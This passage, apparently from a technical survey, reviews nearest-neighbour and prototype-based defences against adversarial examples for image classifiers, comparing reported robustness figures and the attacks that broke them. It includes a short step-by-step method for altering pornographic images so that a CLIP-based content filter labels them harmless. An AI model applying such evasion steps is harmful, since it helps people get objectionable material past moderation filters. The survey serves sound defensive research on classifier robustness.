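Accuracy rose by a roughly fixed number of percentage points each time the store doubled, under both weak and strong attacks. Dubey and colleagues plotted this relation without stating the slope, but their results suggest about 1.8 points per doubling in the grey-box test, where going from 1.3 million ImageNet pictures to a billion web pictures (9.6 doublings) added 17.6 points. At that rate, ten more points would require a store about 44 times as large. This estimate is crude because the two stores also contain different kinds of picture.

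A larger store is more likely to contain pictures that closely resemble the query, which improves accuracy on all queries, including unaltered ones. Between the same two stores, clean accuracy rose by 21 points, more than grey-box accuracy did. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from better classification in general.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, found a similar pattern in ordinary classification, where error was still falling at a billion stored pictures. They also found that a larger store can make up for a smaller network. A network with 21 million parameters and 1.28 million stored pictures made about as many errors as one with 300 million parameters and 70,000 pictures. With modern features and the ImageNet training set as the store, their system reached 83.6 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 86.3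 per cent for a trained output layer on the same features. The large loss of clean accuracy in Dubey and colleagues' system is therefore not inherent in neighbour search. Geirhos and colleagues tested their system on unusual pictures, such as sketches, but not on adversarial examples.

The choice of pictures also matters. Dubey and colleagues built the matched store from social-media pictures that carried at least one of 1,500 hashtags corresponding to ImageNet classes. At equal size, a matched store outperformed a store of random pictures by one to four percentage points. This gap is too small to explain why 50 billion random pictures did worse than a billion matched ones, since a fiftyfold increase is between five and six doublings and should have more than made up the difference. The most likely explanation is that Dubey and colleagues compressed each feature vector to a much coarser code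 to fit 50 billion pictures, which makes the nearest neighbours less accurate. The gain per doubling may also shrink at that scale, and no experiment separated these effects.

Dubey and colleagues also compared features from four layers of the network and found the same trade-off as in the CIFAR-10 tests of Deep kNN. Earlier layers resist attack better because a small change to the pixels has passed through fewer layers that can amplify it. But their features also respond to colours, textures and other differences unrelated to the picture's class, so the nearest neighbours are more often of the wrong class. Later layers gave higher accuracy overall, and they used one of these for their main results.

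### Attacks that use a store

Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks for an attacker who knows about the search. In both, the attacker finds the original picture's 50 nearest neighbours in a database of pictures, which may or may not be the defender's.

The prediction attack adds a term to ordinary PGD. At each step, the attacker computes the direction that would make the network misclassify the query, adds the directions that would make it misclassify the 50 neighbours, with a weight of 0.05 each, and moves the query accordingly. The feature-space attack ignores the network's answer and tries to move the query's features away from those of its neighbours. In symbols, it looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that solves

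$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{x'\in N(x)}\lVert g(x')-g(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $g$ computes the feature vector and $N(x)$ is the set of neighbours. If the query moves far enough, the search returns other pictures, which may belong to other classes.

The defence offered only limited robustness when the attacker had the same billion images as the defender. Dubey and colleagues then gave the attacker random portions of a 500-million-image database, and accuracy fell as the portion grew. A larger portion also overlaps more with the defender's database, so this test did not separate the effect of size from that of overlap. In another test, both sides had 500 million images and only the shared fraction varied. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small. They concluded that the defence is practical if the defender keeps the database secret,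 because an attacker would struggle to collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

The effect of overlap between the attacker's images and the defender's is surprisingly large. Two random samples of 500 million images from one source contain much the same kinds of image, so an attacker could learn from either what the features of another class look like. Overlap may matter because the feature-space attack only moves the query away from 50 particular images, chosen at the start and never updated, and not towards any target. If those 50 are not in the defender's store, the query may still end up among other images of the right class. An attack that moved the query towards a wrong class would depend less on having the same images as the defender.

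Sitawarin and Wagner built such an attack in 2020, which updates the neighbours as the query moves. They used it to beat a small version of this defence on MNIST, as the next section describes. They considered it clearly stronger than the attacks used on the ImageNet system, but they did not run it on that system and declined to conclude that the larger system would fail. No one appears to have published an attack on a billion-image store since.

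### Whether a secret store is like a key

Under Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Some defences against adversarial examples follow this principle literally. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a secret key before classification. The method is public, and the defender can change the key by retraining the network. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) assumes the attacker has the architecture, the training data and the classifier's outputs, but not the key.

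There is some case for letting a defender keep a web-scale image store secret. Athalye and colleagues hold that a convincing test must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries, but they do not require that the attacker know the data. The store is also easier to replace than a labelled training set, because the network supplies the predictions. An operator with feature vectors for 50 billion pictures, which few organisations have, could use a random billion of them at a time. If that selection leaked, the operator could draw another billion, which would share only about 2 per cent of its pictures with the old one, and rebuild the index without collecting or labelling anything.

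Carlini and colleagues also require that an attacker cannot extract the secret by sending queries, and the evidence on this is less favourable. *ImageAuditor* (2026) describes an attack that tests whether a particular picture is in the store of a system that retrieves images to help a generative model answer. The attack works almost equally well on larger stores, and even a single query gives competitive results. A classifier that returns only a label reveals much less than a generative model, so the same attack may not work on it. The attacker would also need to test a huge number of candidate pictures, although many of them would be public.

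The most serious objection is that an attacker may not need the store at all. A guess that is close to an encryption key is normally useless, whereas a collection that resembles the defender's may be nearly as good as the original. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on a filter for pornographic images. The filter gives each query the class of its single nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored pictures, 500 each of harmless, pornographic and borderline content. It takes its features from CLIP, a publicly available network trained on images and their captions. The attack works as follows:

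- Collect 16 harmless pictures, none of them from the store.
- Alter the pornographic picture, by at most 8/255 per colour value, to bring its features as close as possible on average to those of the 16.
- Submit the result to the filter.

The attack cut the share of pornographic pictures that the filter recognised from 91.6 to 4.2 per cent. The attacker knew the feature network but had not seen any of the stored pictures. This result also weakens another argument for the web-scale defence. Dubey and colleagues had noticed that its errors were often between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and argued that such errors would not help someone trying to pass off an objectionable picture as harmless. Under attack, however, this filter classified 89 per cent of the pornographic pictures as harmless.

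The experiment used a tiny store, a single neighbour to decide the class, and three broad classes instead of a thousand, so it does not show that the web-scale defence would fail in the same way. But a larger store offers no obvious protection, because any representative collection will contain harmless pictures near the features the attacker is targeting. Averaging 50 neighbours might force the attacker to move the query further into the wrong class, but nobody seems to have measured how much further.

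Secrecy does not protect a parametric filter much better. Croce and colleagues ran the same attack on a small classifier, trained on CLIP features, that the builders of LAION-5B, a large public image dataset, had used to remove pornographic pictures. An attacker who knew the CLIP network but not the classifier reduced the share of pornographic pictures it recognised from 99.6 to 28.2 per cent, and an attacker who knew both reduced it to zero. In the same two-class test, the share recognised by the neighbour search with ordinary CLIP features fell from 99.4 to 4.2 per cent with its store hidden. The two filters used different versions of CLIP, so the gap does not show that hidden weights are safer than a hidden store.

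*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes relying on secrecy as the main protection from using it as one measure among many. Keeping the store secret is a reasonable extra obstacle, especially if the operator can replace the store. But accuracy against an attacker who lacks the store should not count as the defence's robustness, because the white-box test showed that adversarial examples exist, and a different attack may find them without the store.

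### Better features instead of a larger store

The filter became much more robust when Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, its feature network, with adversarial training, so that small changes to a picture moved its features less. When they repeated the attack, the filter still recognised 75.0 per cent of pornographic pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered ones was 92.2 per cent, slightly higher than before. But when the attacker altered harmless pictures to look pornographic, the filter classified only 50.6 per cent of them correctly. Both figures for altered pictures assume that the store is secret, so an attacker who had it might do better.

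*THAT* (2021) reports a similar benefit on ImageNet. A nearest-neighbour defence kept 45.6 per cent accuracy under PGD, using adversarially trained features from a ResNet-152 and a store of only the 1.3 million training images. Dubey and colleagues needed a billion images to reach 46.2 per cent. Part of the gain came from the larger network, since a ResNet-50 trained in the same way reached 35.3 per cent. *THAT* also reports 23.5 per cent for Dubey and colleagues' defence with the ImageNet store, whereas their own paper reports 28.6, so the attack settings probably differed.

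If robust features can replace most of the store, the search may contribute little. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) replaced the output layer of a robust network with a vote among 50 neighbours and obtained similar accuracy under attack on three datasets. It attributes the robustness to the features rather than to the classification rule.

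## Nearest neighbours on one layer, compared directly with adversarial training

If a nearest-neighbour defence gets most of its robustness from robust features, it may need neither several layers nor a billion pictures. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) proposed a simpler design that replaces the network's last layer with kNN on the output of a single layer. They reported that it withstood larger $\ell_2$ changes than the best defences known at the time. A year later they published a stronger attack, and none of the kNN schemes they tested with it was as robust as an adversarially trained network.

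### The 2019 claim

The engineer trains a network, freezes its weights and stores one layer's output for every training image. For each query, the system computes the same layer's output, finds the 75 closest stored vectors by exact search and returns their majority label. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner used the third of the network's four layers, which outputs 128 numbers per image, so the stored vectors take about 31 MB, compared with 3.8 GB for Deep kNN on the same architecture.

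They hoped to ease the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A robust network's output changes little when its input changes slightly, which makes it hard to separate two similar pictures of different classes. A kNN vote can change abruptly between two such pictures even if their features differ only slightly.

They tried features from several kinds of network, including an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and needs no labels. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ change that fooled each classifier. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the networks and a gradient attack on the kNN classifiers that moves the query's features towards those of a group of training pictures from another class.

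| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean $\ell_2$ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.47 |
| MNIST | kNN on its features | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| MNIST | kNN on raw pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| MNIST | kNN on autoencoder features | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| MNIST | Adversarially trained network | 94.7% | 2.91 |
| MNIST | kNN on its features | 97.3% | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 93.0% | 0.21 |
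| CIFAR-10 | kNN on its features | 93.0% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained network | 80.5% | 1.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | kNN on its features | 79.5% | 2.30 |

The headline figures were 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10. The best earlier MNIST defence they cited, ABS, had a mean of 2.3 and a clean accuracy of 99.0 per cent. They described the loss of clean accuracy as 1.7 percentage points. That matches kNN on adversarially trained features, which had a mean of 3.04, but the autoencoder version was 3.9 points less accurate than ABS.

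On MNIST, the adversarially trained network already reached 2.91 without kNN, so the results gave little reason to prefer kNN to adversarial training. The evidence for kNN came mainly from CIFAR-10, where it nearly doubled the adversarially trained network's measured robustness but reduced the ordinary network's. Such a large gain on one network and a loss on the other could mean that the attack on kNN was weak when the features were robust.

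Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledged that their gradient attack probably missed the smallest successful changes, and they compared it with a decision-based attack on the first 100 test digits. For kNN on a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the decision-based attack found changes averaging about 2.0, much smaller than those the gradient attack found, so the gradients were probably misleading. For two other networks, the gradient attack did at least as well on average. This check could not rule out a better gradient attack.

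They also measured how strongly each feature layer can amplify a small change to the input. The ordinary MNIST network amplified some changes 26-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for the adversarially trained network and 1.5-fold for the autoencoder. Classifiers that used less sensitive features were mostly more robust, which is further evidence that the features affect robustness. This measure is only a rough guide, because multiplying every feature by ten would increase the amplification tenfold without changing any query's nearest neighbours.

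### How the 2020 attack works

The attack that Sitawarin and Wagner published in 2020 also moves the query relative to a set of stored examples, called guides. Half are from one wrong class and half are the nearest examples of the right class. For kNN on raw pixels, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left\{w_i\left(\lVert\tilde{x}_i-(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2-\eta^2\right)+\Delta,\ 0\right\}+c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

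where $\tilde{x}_i$ is a guide and $\eta$ is the distance from the query to its k-th neighbour. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for wrong-class guides, which should end up inside that distance, and −1 for right-class guides, which should end up outside it. The small constant $\Delta$ avoids ties. A binary search finds the value of $c$ that best balances fooling the classifier against keeping the change small.

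The maximum with zero is called a hinge. A guide pulls or pushes the query if it is on the wrong side of the threshold and has no effect once it is safely on the desired side. Unlike the sigmoid in the 2019 attack on Deep kNN, the hinge lets distant guides influence the query and has no exponentials that could overflow with straight-line distances.

In the earlier five-point store of cats and dogs, with the query at (2, 2) and k = 3, the third neighbour is C, at a distance of 2, so $\eta^2$ is 4. The guides are the two nearest dogs, C and D, and the two nearest cats, A and B. Without $\Delta$, the terms are 0 for C, 1 for D, 2 for A and 3 for B, so the attack moves the query towards D and away from the cats.

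At (2.4, 2.4) the label has already changed to "dog", but with the original threshold A's term would still push the query further. The third neighbour is now D, at a squared distance of 2.92, and using that distance as the threshold reduces A's term to zero. The attack therefore recomputes the threshold and the guides every 20 steps, whereas the older attack chose them once. B's term remains positive even though one cat among three neighbours doesn't change the "dog" label. To avoid overshooting, the attack regularly classifies the query and saves the smallest change that has worked so far.

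The attack also runs from four starting points: the original picture and the three nearest training pictures of other classes. A run from another class begins with a successful but large change and tries to shrink it. This helps when the network's features cause gradient descent to get stuck near the original.

To attack kNN on a network's features, the attacker measures distances between feature vectors instead of pictures and computes the gradient through the network. For Deep kNN, the attacker adds up the terms for all layers.

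### Cost compared with searching neighbour regions

The main alternative for kNN on raw pixels is the method in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang et al., 2019). It divides the input space into regions where every input has the same k nearest neighbours. Each region has flat faces, because the points equally far from two stored examples form a flat surface. Finding the point in a region closest to the query is a standard optimisation problem. An exact attack solves this problem for every region with a different label and keeps the closest result.

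With $n$ stored examples, there are up to $\binom{n}{k}$ regions, one for each possible set of $k$ neighbours. Each region has up to $k(n-k)$ faces, because every neighbour must be closer than every other example. For 2,000 digits and $k = 5$, there are up to 265 trillion regions with up to 9,975 faces each. Yang and colleagues therefore also offer an approximate version that searches only a few nearby regions, 50 in this test.

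| k | Attack | Mean $\ell_2$ change | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Approximate region search | 2.99 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Older gradient attack | 3.91 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 2020 attack | 2.97 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Approximate region search | 3.25 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Older gradient attack | 3.98 | 1 minute |
| 5 | 2020 attack | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

With k = 5, the 2020 attack found smaller changes than the approximate region search in less than 1/500 of the time. Region search also fails for kNN on a network's features, because region boundaries that are flat in feature space are usually curved in pixel space. The 2020 attack is still not optimal, since with k = 1, where the smallest successful change can be computed exactly, its changes were 11 per cent larger than that minimum.

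### The matched comparison on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner then tested three published designs and plain kNN against the same two networks, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3. Deep kNN took votes from 75 neighbours on each of four layers. The single-layer version used five neighbours instead of the 75 in the 2019 paper. The small version of the web-scale defence by Dubey and colleagues used 50 neighbours and compressed the features from three layers to 64 numbers. All used the MNIST training set as the store.

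| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Older attack | 2020 attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | – | 2.83 |
| Plain kNN, k = 5 | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| Deep kNN, ordinary features | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| Deep kNN, adversarially trained features | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Single-layer kNN, ordinary features | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
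| Single-layer kNN, adversarially trained features | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Small web-scale design, ordinary features | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Small web-scale design, adversarially trained features | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

The last three columns give mean $\ell_2$ changes. Plain kNN and single-layer kNN on adversarially trained features both looked more robust than the adversarially trained network under the older attack, but not under the 2020 attack, which reduced the mean for plain kNN by a third. The older attack also failed on 3 to 6 per cent of digits for plain kNN and the two single-layer versions, whereas the 2020 attack succeeded on every digit.

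Most of the robustness came from the features. Adversarially trained features added 0.71 over ordinary ones for Deep kNN, 0.78 for the single-layer version and 1.14 for the small web-scale design. Replacing the ordinary network's output with a neighbour vote changed robustness much less, from a loss of 0.14 to a gain of 0.36. On the adversarially trained network, every neighbour vote reduced robustness, by 0.36 to 0.53.

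Adversarial training compares less favourably if clean accuracy also matters. All seven kNN classifiers were more accurate on unaltered digits than the adversarially trained network. The single-layer version on adversarially trained features misclassified 1.3 per cent of them, compared with the network's 3.5 per cent. Its clean accuracy was almost the same as the ordinary network's, and fooling it took changes about 65 per cent larger. This could be a good trade-off for an operator who sees few attacks.

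A fairer test would match clean accuracy too. Training against a limit smaller than 3 would probably give a more accurate but less robust network. If that network reached 98.7 per cent clean accuracy and attacks on it still needed a mean change above 2.30, the neighbour vote would have no advantage left on this measure. Sitawarin and Wagner trained the network with only one limit, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

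They attacked only the first 100 test digits that each model classified correctly, so the digits differed slightly between models, and they did not report how much the changes varied from digit to digit. The networks and the kNN classifiers also faced different attacks. If the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the adversarially trained network's robustness by 15 per cent more than the 2020 attack overestimated Deep kNN's, the two would be about equal. But a better attack on the nearest-neighbour vote would widen the gap, and that seems at least as likely, since the attacks on networks had received more scrutiny.

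The comparison corrected the 2019 claim, but it did not test the autoencoder that produced the 3.07 or any CIFAR-10 classifier. The autoencoder version probably had the same weakness as plain kNN, because its features were almost as insensitive as raw pixels and the older attack had given both similar scores. No one appears to have run the 2020 attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier behind the 2.30, so that figure has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

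### Attacks that must also look credible

Deep kNN's mean change of 1.75 is for an attacker who needs only a wrong label, and the resulting pictures had very low credibility. The mean change rose to 3.39 when at least 98 per cent of neighbours had to come from the wrong class, and to 4.03 when all of them did. Both figures exceed the adversarially trained network's 2.83, which might suggest that Deep kNN is the stronger defence if it is allowed to reject suspicious inputs.

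This comparison is unfair to the network, which had to label every input. Under the conformal guarantee, a credibility threshold of about 0.275 (the 98 per cent level) could also reject up to about 27 per cent of unaltered digits. Tramèr's construction converts such a detector into a classifier that resists changes half as large, here about 1.70 and 2.02, both well below 2.83.

The credibility score may still be useful to an operator who can pass rejected digits to a person and would accept many false alarms to force attackers to make visible changes. Sitawarin and Wagner did not let the adversarially trained network reject its least confident answers at the same false-alarm rate as Deep kNN, or attack both systems with methods designed to avoid rejection. Researchers would need to do both to find out whether Deep kNN is better than adversarial training at forcing visible changes.

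### Larger pictures and $\ell_\infty$ attacks

Later experiments use harder datasets. *ASK* tests kNN on one block of an adversarially trained network, with five neighbours and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows results for the fourth of the network's five blocks.

| Dataset | kNN, sigmoid attack | kNN, *ASK* attack | Network's own output, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 36.7% | 31.7% |
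| Imagenette | 56.5% | 26.7% | 19.6% |

The sigmoid attack again made kNN look much stronger than it was. But even under the better attack, kNN stayed five to seven points ahead of the network's own output, the opposite of the MNIST result. Running the *ASK* attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only to 36.0 per cent. *ASK* does not include the 2020 attack, which Sitawarin and Wagner designed for $\ell_2$ changes, so the two studies differ in both the norm and the attack.

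The choice of layer may explain part of the lead. According to *ASK*, the fifth block is about as robust as the network's output and less robust than the third and fourth, so a vote on the fourth block avoids the less robust end of the network. On the network whose training included the *ASK* attack, kNN led the output by only 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on Imagenette.

*Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* supports this explanation. It applies a nearest-neighbour vote to the layer just before the output, for four training methods on three datasets. Across the twelve combinations, the vote's accuracy under PGD ranged from 2.0 points below the output layer's to 1.9 points above. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the vote lowered clean accuracy by four to seven points. The paper describes no attack aimed at the vote, and such an attack could only lower its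 accuracy under attack.

Ordinary features also fail under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST. Wang and colleagues tested Deep kNN on CIFAR-10 and on two layers of an ordinary MNIST network. On MNIST, a ten-step PGD attack on the network, limited to 80/255, reduced accuracy from 98.8 to 0.06 per cent, while an adversarially trained network kept 62.3 per cent. Their own method, which includes adversarial copies among its stored examples, kept 68.3 per cent, but the attack did not target its nearest-neighbour vote.

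None of these studies used features from the networks that now lead RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 network in *ASK* was less than half as accurate under attack as today's best, so its results don't show whether a neighbour vote would improve a strong network.

### A case for plain nearest neighbours

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, argue for the opposite conclusion. They found that classifying by the single nearest neighbour on raw pixels was more robust than adversarial training to kinds of change that the training had not covered. Their main experiment used all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dog and frog. The adversarially trained networks used TRADES, either with settings tuned for each pair or in a version trained against both kinds of attack.

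| CIFAR-10 pairs, average | Nearest neighbour | TRADES, tuned | TRADES, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.1% | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Under $\ell_\infty$ attack, limit 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Under $\ell_2$ attack, limit 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% | 28.6% |

The $\ell_2$ limit is the $\ell_2$ norm of a change that alters every colour value by 8/255. It is about three and a half times RobustBench's $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. The nearest neighbour did much better than the networks at this limit, though even the tuned networks had trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes.

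However, these tasks have only two classes, with equal numbers of test pictures, so a rule that always answered "dog" would score 50 per cent under any attack. The nearest neighbour's 53.0 per cent is only three points higher, and its clean accuracy is nearly 18 points below the tuned network's. The result shows that adversarially trained networks can fail badly outside their training limits, but it gives little reason to use nearest neighbours on pixels. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend doing so. They suggest searching in other feature spaces, as the single-layer design does.

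Their MNIST results are inconsistent. They report that the nearest neighbour kept 79.4 per cent accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 and 85.4 per cent under $\ell_2$ changes of up to 8.4. Every change within the first limit also lies within the second, so accuracy on the same pictures cannot be higher under the second. The 85.4 per cent also conflicts with the exact calculation for 3s and 5s, in which changes averaging 2.48 were enough to fool the nearest neighbour. A different pixel scale might explain this conflict, but not the higher accuracy under the second limit.

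Hagai and Weiss also compared the nearest-neighbour classifier with 69 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench. It resisted the large $\ell_2$ changes better than almost all of them, and it was also more accurate than almost all of them under $\ell_\infty$ attack on the training pictures. The second result means little, because each training picture is stored, so it is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero.

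For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, TRADES took 7,468 seconds to train on a single graphics card, whereas building the search index took 0.34 seconds. A query took about 0.09 milliseconds with the network and 0.01 milliseconds with the index. The index held only the training images from those two classes, and search time would grow as more images were added.

### Robust neighbour retrieval in 2025

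Ghosh and colleagues proposed a way to find neighbours that should stay the same when the query changes slightly. For each query picture, they compute a pattern that hardly affects the network's output when added to that picture. They then add a dummy class and fine-tune the last layer to assign the query with the pattern to this class, while other pictures keep their labels. Finally, they add the pattern to every stored picture and rank them by how strongly the network assigns them to the dummy class.

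Their main robustness test used 200 training pictures from each of four datasets. They darkened each picture or added random noise, then checked whether the method still ranked the original first, which it did more reliably than searches based on feature distances. They also used two AI models to judge which method's neighbours best matched a query, and the models usually chose the new method's. But the published prompt labelled which set came from the proposed method, which may have influenced the choice.

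Ghosh and colleagues also tried adversarial changes, and report that both their method and the distance-based searches failed to retrieve the correct neighbours. They don't describe the attack, its limit or its success rate, so there is no evidence that the method faced an adaptive attack. If an ordinary attack defeated it, an adaptive one should be at least as effective.

They also give a proof that the neighbours stay the same for all sufficiently small changes to the query, assuming the pattern and the fine-tuned network are fixed. In practice, the system computes a new pattern and fine-tunes the network again for each query, including an altered one, so the proof does not cover attacks on the system as it actually runs.

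## Detectors that compare a query with stored prototypes

Replacing a network's output with a neighbour vote added little robustness in most of the tests so far. Stored points may be more useful for the narrower job of deciding whether to trust the network's label. Detectors of this kind compare a query's feature vector with reference points, called prototypes, and reject the query if it looks out of place. Deep kNN's credibility score is one example. Other detectors keep far less than the whole training set, and some keep only one average per class.

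### Stored examples against class averages

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, tested two well-known detectors on the same features. They averaged each filter's output over the image, so a layer with 512 filters gives a vector of 512 numbers. They then computed one score per layer.

The first detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to fill around a query. It finds the k nearest reference examples, at distances $r_1$ to $r_k$, and computes

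$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

When points fill many dimensions, most of a query's neighbours lie near the outer edge, at almost the same distance, because volume grows so quickly with radius. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, but doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024. The score ignores the neighbours' labels and is higher when their distances are more alike. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Adversarial examples tend to score higher than ordinary pictures.

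The second detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the query lies from the average of each class. It gives more weight to directions in which the training data vary little:

$$M(x)=-\min_{c}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A deviation of 1 in the first feature then adds 0.25 to the distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 4. Before computing the score, the detector also nudges the picture towards the nearest class average, which can better separate ordinary and adversarial inputs.

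The two detectors need very different amounts of memory. At 512 four-byte numbers per picture, one layer's features for the CIFAR-10 training set take 102 MB, while ten class averages and a covariance matrix take 1.1 MB. For ImageNet, the figures are 2.6 GB and 3.1 MB. An LID detector can search a smaller reference set, such as the correctly classified test pictures that Craighero and colleagues used. The detector would count as parametric if the engineer fixed the size of that set in advance.

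A logistic regression combines the layer scores into a probability that the input is adversarial. It needs labelled examples of adversarial and non-adversarial inputs, so Craighero and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples from the attack it would be tested on. In a harder test, they trained it only on the one-step attack. They used three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and two networks. The attacks included DeepFool, which looks for a small $\ell_2$ change by approximating the network with a linear classifier at each step.

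The table shows their results averaged over the six combinations of dataset and network. The figures are AUROC scores, the percentage of the time that a detector ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

| Attack | LID, trained on this attack | Mahalanobis, trained on this attack | LID, trained on one-step attack | Mahalanobis, trained on one-step attack |
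|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 98.8 | 99.8 | – | – |
| Iterated | 96.1 | 98.6 | 73.4 | 97.4 |
| DeepFool | 83.0 | 88.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 82.9 | 91.9 | 76.4 | 87.3 |

The Mahalanobis detector scored higher than LID in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack when both detectors had trained on the attack, and in all 18 when the attack was new to them. In two of those 18, LID did worse than guessing. The nudge does not explain the Mahalanobis detector's lead, because tuning set it to zero in five of six cases for the Carlini–Wagner attack, where the gap was widest.

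Much of LID's disadvantage may come from using straight-line distance on features with unequal spreads, rather than from comparing queries with stored examples instead of class averages. The evidence comes from a third detector in the same study, a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data and keeps the training points that determine it. Craighero and colleagues first rescaled the features so that they varied equally in every direction, which makes much the same correction as the covariance matrix. In one setting, rescaling raised the detector's score from 82.6 to 90.2, compared with 87.4 for the Mahalanobis detector. Across all the Carlini–Wagner tests, the rescaled detector averaged 93.0, slightly above the Mahalanobis detector's 91.9. The Mahalanobis detector, which is parametric, still performed about as well with much less memory.

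### Attacks that make the features look normal

None of the attacks in that study was adapted to the detectors. Craighero and colleagues expected an attacker to struggle to fool all three detectors at once, but did not test this.

Athalye and colleagues broke the LID detector in 2018. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes their attack. The attacker keeps altering the picture after its label changes, until the network is highly confident in the wrong answer, and does not use the detector at all. A likely reason this works is that a picture that has only just crossed the boundary lies between two classes, where its neighbours are unusually distant, whereas a picture far inside the wrong class has neighbours at ordinary distances.

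Aldahdooh and colleagues ran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The LID detector caught 45 per cent of the adversarial examples and raised false alarms on 15 per cent of harmless inputs, even though its training data included examples from the same attack.

Detection fell even further when the attacker used a slightly different network. When the attacker ran PGD at 8/255 on the protected network, the LID detector caught 94 per cent of the adversarial examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues then ran PGD on a substitute network that differed only in one extra dropout layer, which switches off random units during training. The detector caught 3 per cent of those examples, apparently because it had learned to recognise one attack's effect on one network.

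A third detector, which Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses kernel density estimation. It places a small bump of density on every stored training example and adds up the bumps at the query's position:

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x_i\in X_c}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The set $X_c$ contains the training examples of the class that the network predicted, $h$ gives the output of the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets the kernel width. A low density suggests that the query does not belong to that class. This detector is instance-based because every stored example contributes to the sum.

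The density is also a smooth function of the input, so an attacker can add a term to the loss that rewards high density in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner defeated this detector and nine others in 2017 with loss functions designed for the purpose. Aldahdooh and colleagues found it weak even without such a loss. They combined it with a measure of the network's uncertainty and trained it on each attack in turn. Over 18 attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined detector caught an average of 46 per cent of adversarial examples with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, while LID caught 67 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. On PGD examples from the substitute network, the combined detector's detection rate fell from 92 to 2 per cent.

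The Mahalanobis detector has no obvious protection against the same approach. It nudges a picture along the gradient that moves the picture's features towards the nearest class average, and an attacker could follow that gradient for many steps to make an adversarial example look typical of the wrong class. Neither Craighero and colleagues nor Aldahdooh and colleagues tried this, so their results do not show how large a change it would require.

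More recent tests suggest that an attacker may not need to adapt to defeat the Mahalanobis detector. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) tested it on equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures. On CIFAR-10 it classified 91 per cent of inputs correctly under PGD but only 69 per cent under AutoAttack. On ImageNet it flagged every picture as adversarial, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. A badly chosen threshold could cause that, but its AUROC scores, which do not depend on a threshold, were also close to chance, between 49 and 55. Kaul and colleagues were promoting a competing detector and may not have tuned this one carefully.

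### Neural Rejection and its stored points

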